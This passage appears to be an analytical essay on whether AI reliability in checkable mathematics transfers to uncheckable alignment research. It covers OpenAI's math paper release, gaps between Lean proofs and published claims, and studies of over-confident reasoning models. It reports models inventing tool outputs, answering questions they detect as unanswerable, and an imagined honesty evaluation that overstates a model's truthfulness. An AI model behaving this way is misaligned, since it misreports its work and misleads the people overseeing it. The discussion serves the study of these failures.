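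Suppose that 5% of the published manuscripts turn out to be seriously wrong. The model might have made serious errors in 5% of its papers, with no effective review at OpenAI, or in half of its papers, with OpenAI's reviewers catching about 95% of the wrong ones. In the second case, out of 1,000 papers, the reviewers would have rejected 474 of the 500 wrong ones, leaving 26 among 526 published papers, or about 5%. Readers of the published manuscripts couldn't tell which case they were in. But a model that is wrong 5% of the time might do useful alignment research with little supervision, whereas one that is wrong half the time clearly needs the reviewers.

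Selecting results for significance can also make the published work less reliable than the unpublished work. A proof with a hidden mistake can appear to settle almost any question, because its conclusion doesn't have to be true. A company that publishes its most striking results will therefore tend to publish some mistakes too, unless it checks those results more strictly than the others.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. To calculate an error rate, outsiders would also need to see what the model wrote for each problem, so that they could separate the problems it left unanswered from those for which it confidently gave a wrong proof.

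The figure of 4,000 may be a poor denominator. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model had some freedom to choose questions it could answer, and its success rate would be weaker evidence of how it does on questions that people bring to it.

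An earlier and much smaller project reported its failures along with its successes. Mathematicians including Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems in several areas. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the remaining 8. Readers can therefore calculate that it beat the best known solution about a third of the time.

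That is a proper success rate, but it still isn't e. AlphaEvolve searches for solutions that a program can score, so its users can see when a result is worse than the record, and such a result is not a confident error. Its 34% also can't be compared with the 9% for OpenAI's model, because the problems were different and improving slightly on a known solution is much easier than answering an open question.

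### What mathematicians made of it

Some mathematicians were delighted. The October release included a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that if a person had done it, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked," according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said that the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

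Others couldn't get through the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. Lee reports in Information Age that he thought "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

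Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. Either a public model caught an error that OpenAI had published, or it wrongly rejected an important theorem. Nobody can tell which until a specialist works through the paper.

Errors in an unreadable proof are less likely to be caught, though the proof may be correct, because readers who give up early won't reach mistakes that come later. The way OpenAI released the papers made this worse. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that OpenAI supplied summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and that outsiders have no access to the model. A mathematician who got stuck therefore could not ask it to explain a step.

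The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the results. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the group called their publication the beginning, not the completion, of the work of understanding them. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and regarded the publication of more than 700 files at once as a display of power rather than scholarship.

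Sutherland's view of the errors was closer to the middle. He expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof, which were the majority.

### Before and after outsiders read the work

The withdrawals can support either side of the larger argument. An optimist can say that mathematics worked as it should. Somebody found a wrong sign, and within a day the company had withdrawn everything that depended on it. Nobody had to debate whether the sign was wrong. A field that corrects errors this quickly and clearly can tolerate a fairly high error rate, as long as readers don't build much on a result before others have checked it.

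A pessimist can point out that OpenAI missed the error before publication. The file name of one withdrawn manuscript, on certain eight-dimensional objects in algebraic geometry, includes the date 18 September in Retraction Watch's link to it. If the model finished it that day, the company had 18 days before publication to find the mistake. It employs mathematicians, has strong models to help them and knew that thousands of sceptical experts would look for errors.

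OpenAI had said that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, so it never claimed to have caught every error. The episode shows which errors got through a review that the company thought sufficient for a public release with a warning, but it can't show how good the company's best review would be.

Outsiders may not see alignment research in time to correct it. A company may use an internal study of a model's honesty to decide whether to launch it, and publish the study later or not at all. A correction like the one that took a day in October would then have to come from inside the company.

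## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves to judgement

Well under half of the main results in OpenAI's October release came with a Lean proof, and several mathematicians wished more had. An accepted Lean proof leaves almost no doubt that the theorem stated in the Lean file is true. But readers usually want to know whether the theorem in the paper is true, and whether the company has achieved what it announced.

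Sienicki and Sienicki, who used Lean files in their audit of the August results, distinguish three things. The *formal theorem* is the statement encoded in Lean, the *published theorem* is the statement that the paper's written argument is meant to prove, and the *announced achievement* is what people claim the theorem amounts to. Lean doesn't compare these, so someone has to judge whether the formal and published theorems mean the same thing. Comparing the published theorem with the announcement also requires someone to judge the theorem's scope, its importance and how much of it was already known.

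### A valid proof with the wrong title

For every natural number n, n² + n is even, because it equals n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Suppose an AI system nevertheless sets out to refute this. It defines c as the smallest n for which n² + n is odd, proves in Lean that c is less than 10, and writes a paper called "A counterexample below ten". The Lean file contains these two statements, followed by a proof:

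```
noncomputable def c : ℕ := sInf {n | Odd (n ^ 2 + n)}
theorem counterexample_below_ten : c < 10
```

Lean accepts the proof, although no counterexample exists. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, and `sInf`, which gives the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 if the set is empty. The set of counterexamples is empty, so c is 0, which is less than 10. The proof therefore establishes only that there is either a counterexample below 10 or none.

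The repair takes one line. The system should have stated that some n below ten makes n² + n odd, which it could never have proved. But a reader has to know how `sInf` treats an empty set to notice the fault, and in a large project the faulty definition may be buried under many others. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use the same default value in a more elaborate example, where Lean accepts a calculation with a number that doesn't exist.

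Even so, Lean greatly reduces what people have to read. They can skip the proof, however long it is, if they check the final statement and every definition it depends on.

### Navier–Stokes: one theorem, perhaps two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that it can. In the solution, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force, but the prize rules accept a solution that uses one.

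An internal model found the argument in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. OpenAI released the paper and the Lean code. Four weeks later, Bastounis and colleagues reported that the paper and the code don't correspond.

They first use a small example to show how this can happen. The claim is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that uses the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the translation would have assumed the original argument was sound.

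This happens because AI systems usually produce these translations by drafting a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide, and revising it until the kernel accepts it. The kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the written argument. If the written argument has an error, the system must depart from it to succeed, which corrects the error in the Lean version but leaves it in the paper. A researcher who estimated e, the error rate, by counting how many of a model's papers have accepted Lean proofs would be measuring how often the theorems are provable, and could miss every paper whose written argument is wrong.

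In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues examined two bounds. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a smooth function F of two variables. N⁻¹F is the function, with average value zero, whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma limits its size:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The bound in the paper is stronger because it requires one fewer order of derivatives, so a proof of the weaker bound does not establish it.

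The gap comes from a difference in method. Both arguments break F into waves and add up their sizes, but the terms shrink as the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and as the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the paper's bound looks plausible, but the Lean proof doesn't check it.

The other bound is part of an argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same. In the paper, the bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions, while in Lean it also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The two versions use different inequalities, and the resulting bounds are hard to compare.

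Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that either bound in the paper is false, and they take no view on whether the written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports the same view from Hansen, along with OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two different proofs.

That reply is a reasonable defence of the theorem, since one valid proof is enough. OpenAI had also described the code as a formalisation of the paper's "results", which need not include every step of the argument. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that isn't in the paper. A mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in later work is relying on ordinary human review.

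NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but find the 166-page manuscript very hard to read, so it may not have had much close reading. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch between the manuscript and the Lean proof. It matters more to people who hope to learn a method from the manuscript, because Lean didn't check the method.

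### Whether AI can check the translation

Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because someone would still have to check that the translation matches the code and then compare it with the original paper.

AI can help with that comparison. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether the Lean version of Lemma 8.6 matched the original, and it pointed out the extra derivative in less than four minutes. The same model family had produced the Lean version. However, they had told the model which lemma to check and asked it for discrepancies, and they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. As with errors in proofs, confirming a suspected mismatch is probably easier than finding one in a whole paper.

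In spring 2026 Meta announced a larger attempt, a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean with about 45,000 verified declarations. It relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then looked at the files. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved statements in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly those already in mathlib. These verdicts come from critics and cover only part of the collection, but they suggest that the AI checkers caught few of the mistranslations, even though every declaration had passed Lean.

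Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always tell whether a piece of mathematics has a definite meaning to translate. Their proof uses definitions that make sense only if certain equations have no solutions, and no general procedure can decide whether such equations have solutions. This rules out a perfect translator, but human translators have no general procedure either. The result is weak evidence about how often a good translator would fail on an ordinary paper, because authors rarely define things this way.

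### Yang–Mills: what counts as existence

In the Navier–Stokes case, the formal theorem matched the announcement well, but there was a mismatch in the supporting argument. OpenAI's next claim on a Millennium Prize Problem led to a dispute about the theorem itself.

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but mathematicians want a proof that the quantum theory exists as a well-defined object, without approximations. Solving the prize problem requires that proof and a proof that the theory has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

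On 26 October OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of two theories: quantum chromodynamics, which describes quarks and the strong force, and what it called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. It said the work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which it described as part of the prize problem. OpenAI did not release the argument or the Lean code that day. It gave them to five physicists, chaired by David Gross.

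On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in Lean match the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agrees with the written treatment. A week later they said they were satisfied and released the code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they judged the existence part of the problem solved. The proof gives no information about the mass gap.

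The code is about a million lines long, and the written proof is 1,147 pages, which the physicists did not claim to understand fully. Their endorsement was still reasonable because they were vouching for the statement and could rely on the kernel to check the logic.

In a later statement, dated 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. So the fault in the n² + n example also occurred, in a milder form, in one of the most prominent AI results of the year. The physicists also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on.

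Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks the result still falls short of the announcement. The official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of *weak existence* by compactness unless the prover also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind, and that nobody has separately established the mass gap or anything comparable.

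A compactness argument shows that at least some approximations in a sequence converge to a limit, but it may not show what the limit is like. The limit can lack a property that every approximation has. For example, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. Similarly, every approximation to a physical theory could have a mass gap while the theory they approach has none, so it matters what the prover can show about the limit.

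The committee defends itself by arguing that the hard question was whether the theorem proved is the one announced, and that its members tested this with stricter demands than OpenAI's own. Its five members include Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion. Witten, the exclusion's other author, called the proof a "very important milestone", according to Mint, but a result can be a milestone without meeting the prize's conditions.

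Neither side's case depends on a fault in the Lean proof, and nobody claims that OpenAI has proved the mass gap. The two sides disagree about whether the properties established for the limit are enough for the existence part of the problem. The committee's stronger tests may answer Woit's objection if they cover the properties that the prize description requires. If they show only that the limit can properly be called Yang–Mills, his objection stands. Someone has to compare the tests with the description to decide, and the million lines of checked logic don't make that easier.

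OpenAI's broader claims have less support. Woit points out that the supposed completion of the Standard Model has no Higgs field, which physicists need to explain why particles such as the electron have mass. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material and marked each item as unassessed. A month after the announcement, the physicists had vouched for the part about pure Yang–Mills theory but not for the two results in the headline.

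### The same fault in an experiment

The imaginary honesty study can go wrong in the same way as the n² + n paper. Suppose the agent writes a script that counts a response as truthful unless it contains a false statement. The model under test declines to answer 900 of the 1,000 questions and lies in 20 of the 100 answers it gives. The script correctly counts 980 of the 1,000 responses, or 98%, as truthful, and anyone who reruns it will get the same figure, but the model lied in one in five of the answers it gave.

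A refusal contains no false statement, so the script counts it as a success, just as the Lean definition turned "no such number" into 0. In both cases the work is correct under a definition that is slightly wrong. If the agent then reports that the model is honest in general, it adds a second mismatch, between the result and the report, like the one Woit alleges between OpenAI's theorem and its announcement.

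The honesty study is harder to repair than the n² + n paper, where the kernel can check everything else once the statement is right. Even if the agent leaves out refusals, it still has to decide what to do about answers that are true but misleading, and it has to separate lies from mistakes. A model that doesn't know 20 of the answers and guesses wrongly gets the same score as one that knows them all and lies 20 times. To tell them apart, the agent needs evidence of what the model believed, which it can only get through another measure that might be wrong. Researchers have no definition of honesty that everyone accepts, whereas mathematicians can often agree on a definition, though sometimes only after years of argument.

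### What outsiders needed to find the mismatches

Bastounis and colleagues could expose the Navier–Stokes mismatch within a month because OpenAI had published both the paper and the code, so they could compare lines from each. With Yang–Mills, critics at first had only a press release. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, written soon after the announcement, Woit complained that it was hard to know exactly what OpenAI was claiming and wondered whether the proof covered only a small volume of space. He made his more precise objection after the committee released the code.

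The committee had withheld the material so that it could be published with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. In their November statement, the committee's members still favour a short, fixed delay for such cases, but concede that the group applying the policy shouldn't set it. Such a delay would be easier to defend if the company also held back its announcement. Instead, the claim circulated for two weeks before outsiders could test it.

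In alignment research, the equivalent of the Lean code would be the questions, full transcripts, scoring script and a record of discarded runs, while a summary with a chart would be more like the press release. An outsider who had the full set of materials could find the 900 refusals in minutes.

Woit could also judge the result against the prize description, which Jaffe and Witten had written long before OpenAI had a proof, so the company couldn't adjust the description to fit. A safety institute or another outside group could similarly write down, before a study begins, how a model would have to behave to count as honest and which results would count against it. People would disagree about the details, but the researchers could no longer choose the definition after seeing the results.

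The committee's stronger tests suggest a further safeguard. Outsiders could design their own test of the company's claim that a model is honest and run it on the model. They would need access to the model, which published files alone don't provide. The outsiders might also share the company's blind spots, so passing their test would be less conclusive than an accepted proof of an agreed statement.

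Someone has to do this work. Millennium Prize Problems attract experts who will volunteer to compare a paper with its code, and even they described the work as slow. Few of the October manuscripts with Lean proofs are likely to get the same attention. A routine honesty evaluation of a model update would probably get less, unless a company or a government pays someone to look for mismatches.

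## Experiments on transfer from checkable to uncheckable tasks

If a model that became reliable in mathematics also became reliable elsewhere, outside reviewers would have fewer errors to find. The optimistic inference depends on this transfer. Researchers can test part of it by training a model on mathematics and measuring its performance on other work.

### The claim and the reply

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that models already show "substantial generalization" from tasks that people can verify to tasks that they can't. He compared reinforcement learning with the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As he recalled it, OpenAI's GPT-1 learned largely from fan fiction and didn't generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad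 sample of the internet and started to generalise. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to produce similar generalisation as developers move from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks.

Amodei still had a little doubt about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel objected that if the models really generalised, it shouldn't matter so much whether a task can be verified. Amodei replied that he was almost sure the approach would work because of the generalisation he already saw. If it fell short, he expected many skills to carry over, but not all. A forum commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees with him, but adds that models tend to do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on.

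Bowkis and colleagues accept that models do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but they don't think this is evidence of transfer from checkable tasks. Most readers can tell whether a letter is clear, so developers can train models on writing directly, using human ratings or the model's own criticism. The skill may not have come from training on mathematics. If direct training explains it, we shouldn't expect the same success on tasks where human ratings are systematically wrong.

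Testing commercial models can't show whether skill transfers from checkable to uncheckable tasks, because their developers have trained them on both. Researchers need to train a model on checkable tasks alone and then test it on a different kind of task.

### How the same reward could help and harm

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, sums up training on checkable answers as "check the destination, skip the path". Such training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a correct answer.

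Training that rewards correct final answers can encourage habits it doesn't reward directly. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398. If it notices that the answer must be divisible by 4, and that 398 isn't, it can go back and find 408. Attempts that include such checks reach the right answer more often, so training makes checking and backtracking more common. Both habits would also be useful in reviewing an experiment.

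But the reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The model therefore learns to guess. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that four well-known benchmarks create the same incentive, including GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems that developers also use for training. Under the scoring in First Proof's third round, the same guess would score −0.9 on average.

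Training on mathematics could therefore make a model more accurate on questions it can answer and less honest about the ones it can't.

### Transfer to other tasks with known answers

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on maths problems only. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on four maths benchmarks from 27.7% to 53.8%. It also raised the model's average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, from 45.7% to 53.2%. Training the model instead to imitate a larger model's worked solutions improved its maths almost as much, but lowered its average on the other four tests to 21.1%.

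The result also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by arguing that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. In an idealised version of their theory, a model facing a new problem keeps only the strategies that its training most favoured for similar problems, in their old proportions. Its chance of choosing a strategy that works is then

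(old share of favoured strategies that work) / (old share of all favoured strategies)

Suppose a model uses strategy A on 50% of its attempts at a new kind of problem, B on 30% and C on 20%. Maths training then eliminates C and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. If only B works on the new problem, the model's chance of using the right strategy rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If only C works, that chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and harm another, and two models that start with different mixes of strategies can move in opposite directions.

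To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, sampling 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to that question. Those strategies may have been new, or too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

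This explanation gives some reason for caution about alignment research. A reviewer of the honesty study should list rival explanations and sometimes leave the question open. Training on maths problems with a single known answer doesn't reward either, so it could make both less common.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tests every pairing of different training and test subjects among mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. In nine of the twelve pairings, the bound on the trained model's accuracy was better than the untrained model's result. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on.

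In all three studies, however, the researchers could check answers in the new subject against a key. The studies therefore show that skill can carry over from one checkable task to another, but they don't show that it carries over to uncheckable tasks, which the optimistic inference requires.

### Transfer to open-ended conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to testing Amodei's claim. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the same method and 5,000 prompts each, but varied the prompts and the source of the reward. For some copies, a program or a small model checked the final answer against a known one. For others, a *reward model*, trained on human preferences, scored the whole response without an answer key.

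They then tested the copies on mathematics and on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On these two benchmarks, an AI judge compares each response with another model's and picks the better one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in mathematics and the percentage of comparisons won on the other two.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
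|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answers checked | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, answers checked | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Amodei was right that training on checkable tasks can improve performance on other tasks. Training on maths problems alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. That was nearly half the gain from training on conversation, and on Arena-Hard the share was about 70%.

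But widening the range of checkable questions helped much less than Amodei would predict. Moving from maths to many subjects added about five points on AlpacaEval and fewer than two on Arena-Hard. Another model of the same size, which other researchers trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 maths problems. These small models gave fairly short answers without an extended reasoning stage, so the gains might not level off at the scale he had in mind.

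The open-ended requests had no answer key, so the scores depend on the judge's preferences. When Yin, Fu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same responses in place of the original judge, the conversation-trained copy's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the maths-trained copy's from 29.9 to 8.9. Both judges preferred the conversation-trained copy, and with the original judge its lead on Arena-Hard remained after an adjustment for length and formatting. This is good evidence about which responses AI judges prefer, but weaker evidence about which are correct, because two judges that both favour confident answers would also agree.

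Most of these requests are also the kind of fuzzy task that Bowkis and colleagues consider easy to supervise. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen on a task where people's preferences were systematically wrong.

### Whether training on approval hides errors

The same experiment bears on the worry that training on human approval makes a model's errors more convincing, because in this case such training made faulty reasoning less common. The conversation-trained copy never had its answers checked, yet the share of its maths test answers that contained faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. Training on checked maths problems gave about the same result. Yin, Fu and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences.

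This is evidence about how often the model makes errors, whereas the argument from optimisation pressure is mainly about how often reviewers catch them. If the remaining 20% of errors are harder to notice than the original 26.6%, more of them might get past reviewers even though the model made fewer mistakes.

To test this, researchers could take wrong answers from before and after the training, mix them with correct ones, and ask people who have little time or expertise to judge them. The researchers would have to use a checkable subject so that they knew which answers were wrong. But the reviewers would be in much the same position as someone reading an alignment study they can't fully check.

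### Questions that should get no answer

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rewarding models for answering can do harm. Models were asked for things that require a particular tool, such as the current time in a named village, but weren't given the tool. A model should say that it can't answer, but models sometimes invent a tool and report its output.

Qwen2.5-7B invented tools more often as training on the GSM8K maths problems improved its maths, although the training didn't involve tools. Training it to use tools had a much larger effect. Its rate of inventing tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2% when it had to write out its reasoning before acting, but only to 41.4% with the same training and no written reasoning. Its score on a standard test of following instructions barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the problem. Qwen3-32B,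 a newer and larger model, invented tools in only 5.1% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 8.8% with it on.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a broader benchmark of unanswerable questions, also found that reasoning training made models more accurate but less willing to *abstain*, or decline to answer when they should. Ravikumar puts the average drop in abstention at 24%, based on just two pairs of models. Giving one model more time to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another.

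*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six families of models and 83 people. Some of the questions were school maths problems with a necessary number removed, such as asking how much a baker earned on Monday but giving only the price of a loaf. The reasoning models were worse at spotting such questions than the people were, and generally worse than versions of the same models without reasoning training.

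The models often identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can detect that a question has no answer and still give one. These findings weaken the hope that an AI good enough to do research would warn its users about its own bad work.

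Developers can train models to decline more reliably when they can't complete a task. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once they had established that information was missing. Correct abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. Their models were small, though, and other attempts have had more mixed results. Yin, Sha and colleagues worked with the model that invented tools in 90.2% of cases after its tool training. Training it on examples of honest refusals cut that rate to 55.8%, but its score on tasks where it had the right tool fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

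*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that rewarding models for abstaining can make training collapse. This could happen, for example, with a common training method that compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If the model says "I don't know" every time, all its attempts earn the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from and may never start answering again.

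All these researchers knew which questions had no answer, usually because they had removed the number or tool needed to answer them, so they could measure the fault and train against it. In alignment research, people often disagree about whether there is enough evidence to answer a question, so the training examples would be hard to label.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model that always answers could still be useful if it gave a confidence level with each answer. It is *calibrated* if these levels match its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Reviewers could then concentrate on the answers with low confidence.

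Ordinary maths training seems to make this worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B became more accurate during such training but also more confident, including when it was wrong. A measure of its overconfidence on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. If reviewers skip the answers a model is sure about, this kind of change means they catch a smaller share of its errors.

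*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers doesn't produce calibration, so developers have to train for it separately. Its method improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code.

A common way to reward calibration is to penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 30% of the time. If it states 90% confidence, its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If it states 30%, the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, the lowest possible. So the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

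Calculating the penalty for miscalibrated confidence requires knowing whether the answer was right. Developers can therefore train a model to be calibrated about proofs and programs, but not about claims such as being 90% sure that another model is honest. The calibration it learned in mathematics might carry over to such claims, but tests on more mathematics and code can't show whether it does.

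### Two stand-ins for tasks nobody can grade

Researchers can't directly measure transfer to a task they can't grade. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, in the hope that it will learn to design a good one. Suppose one of those evaluations counts refusals as truthful, as the script in the imaginary study did. A model that correctly predicts a score of 98% gets full marks, but may have learned only how the flawed evaluation behaves.

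This is why they propose the two stand-ins mentioned earlier, tasks that only experts can judge and research finished after the model's training cutoff. Both have known answers but resemble ungradable tasks in other ways. For example, a pharmacist can tell whether a plan for combining several drugs is safe, while most patients can only judge how sensible it sounds. Researchers could train a model on patients' ratings and then ask pharmacists to grade its plans. If the patients' ratings rose while the pharmacists' grades fell, the model would have learned to exploit the patients' ignorance.

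Researchers could test a model on a finished project by giving it the team's early notes, meeting records and code, asking it to continue, and comparing its conclusions with what the team found. Bowkis and colleagues note that older, weaker models have earlier training cutoffs, so there are more finished projects to test them on.

Either stand-in would test the optimistic inference better than another maths benchmark would. Researchers could give one of two copies of a model extra training in mathematics, then compare the copies' error rates on drug plans or unfinished projects. They could also check whether each copy was less confident when it was wrong, and how many of its errors a novice caught. If the maths-trained copy did better on all of these measures, the case for transfer would be much stronger.

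The stand-in would still differ from the real task. The drug plans are hard only for novices, so the test shows how a model behaves when it knows more than its supervisors but other people can still check it. It can't show what happens when the experts are wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists would probably have approved of a paper on the luminiferous aether. Finished research may also be unrepresentative, because people are more likely to finish projects whose questions have a clear answer. Some of the answers they publish will also be wrong.

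Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to close the gap. One is to get better at evaluating the real task, for instance by breaking it into parts that people can judge. The other is to understand generalisation well enough to predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody can grade. The second seems some way off, because training on the same 48,000 maths problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions even on tasks with an answer key.

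## What is seen when AI does alignment research

Researchers have also given AI agents real alignment problems, or problems close to them. So far, the agents have done well when a program scores the result and badly when an expert has to judge it.

### Fixing faults that a benchmark can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents could train common faults out of other models. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training).

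Chen and colleagues chose this task partly because public benchmarks already measure these faults. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that people can assess only with flawed judgement, whereas Chen and colleagues use a benchmark to test whether a fix works.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a way to train the model and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. AI monitors checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use benchmark questions or a stronger model's answers. After about half an hour of training, a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agent saw the scores but not the test questions, then tried again.

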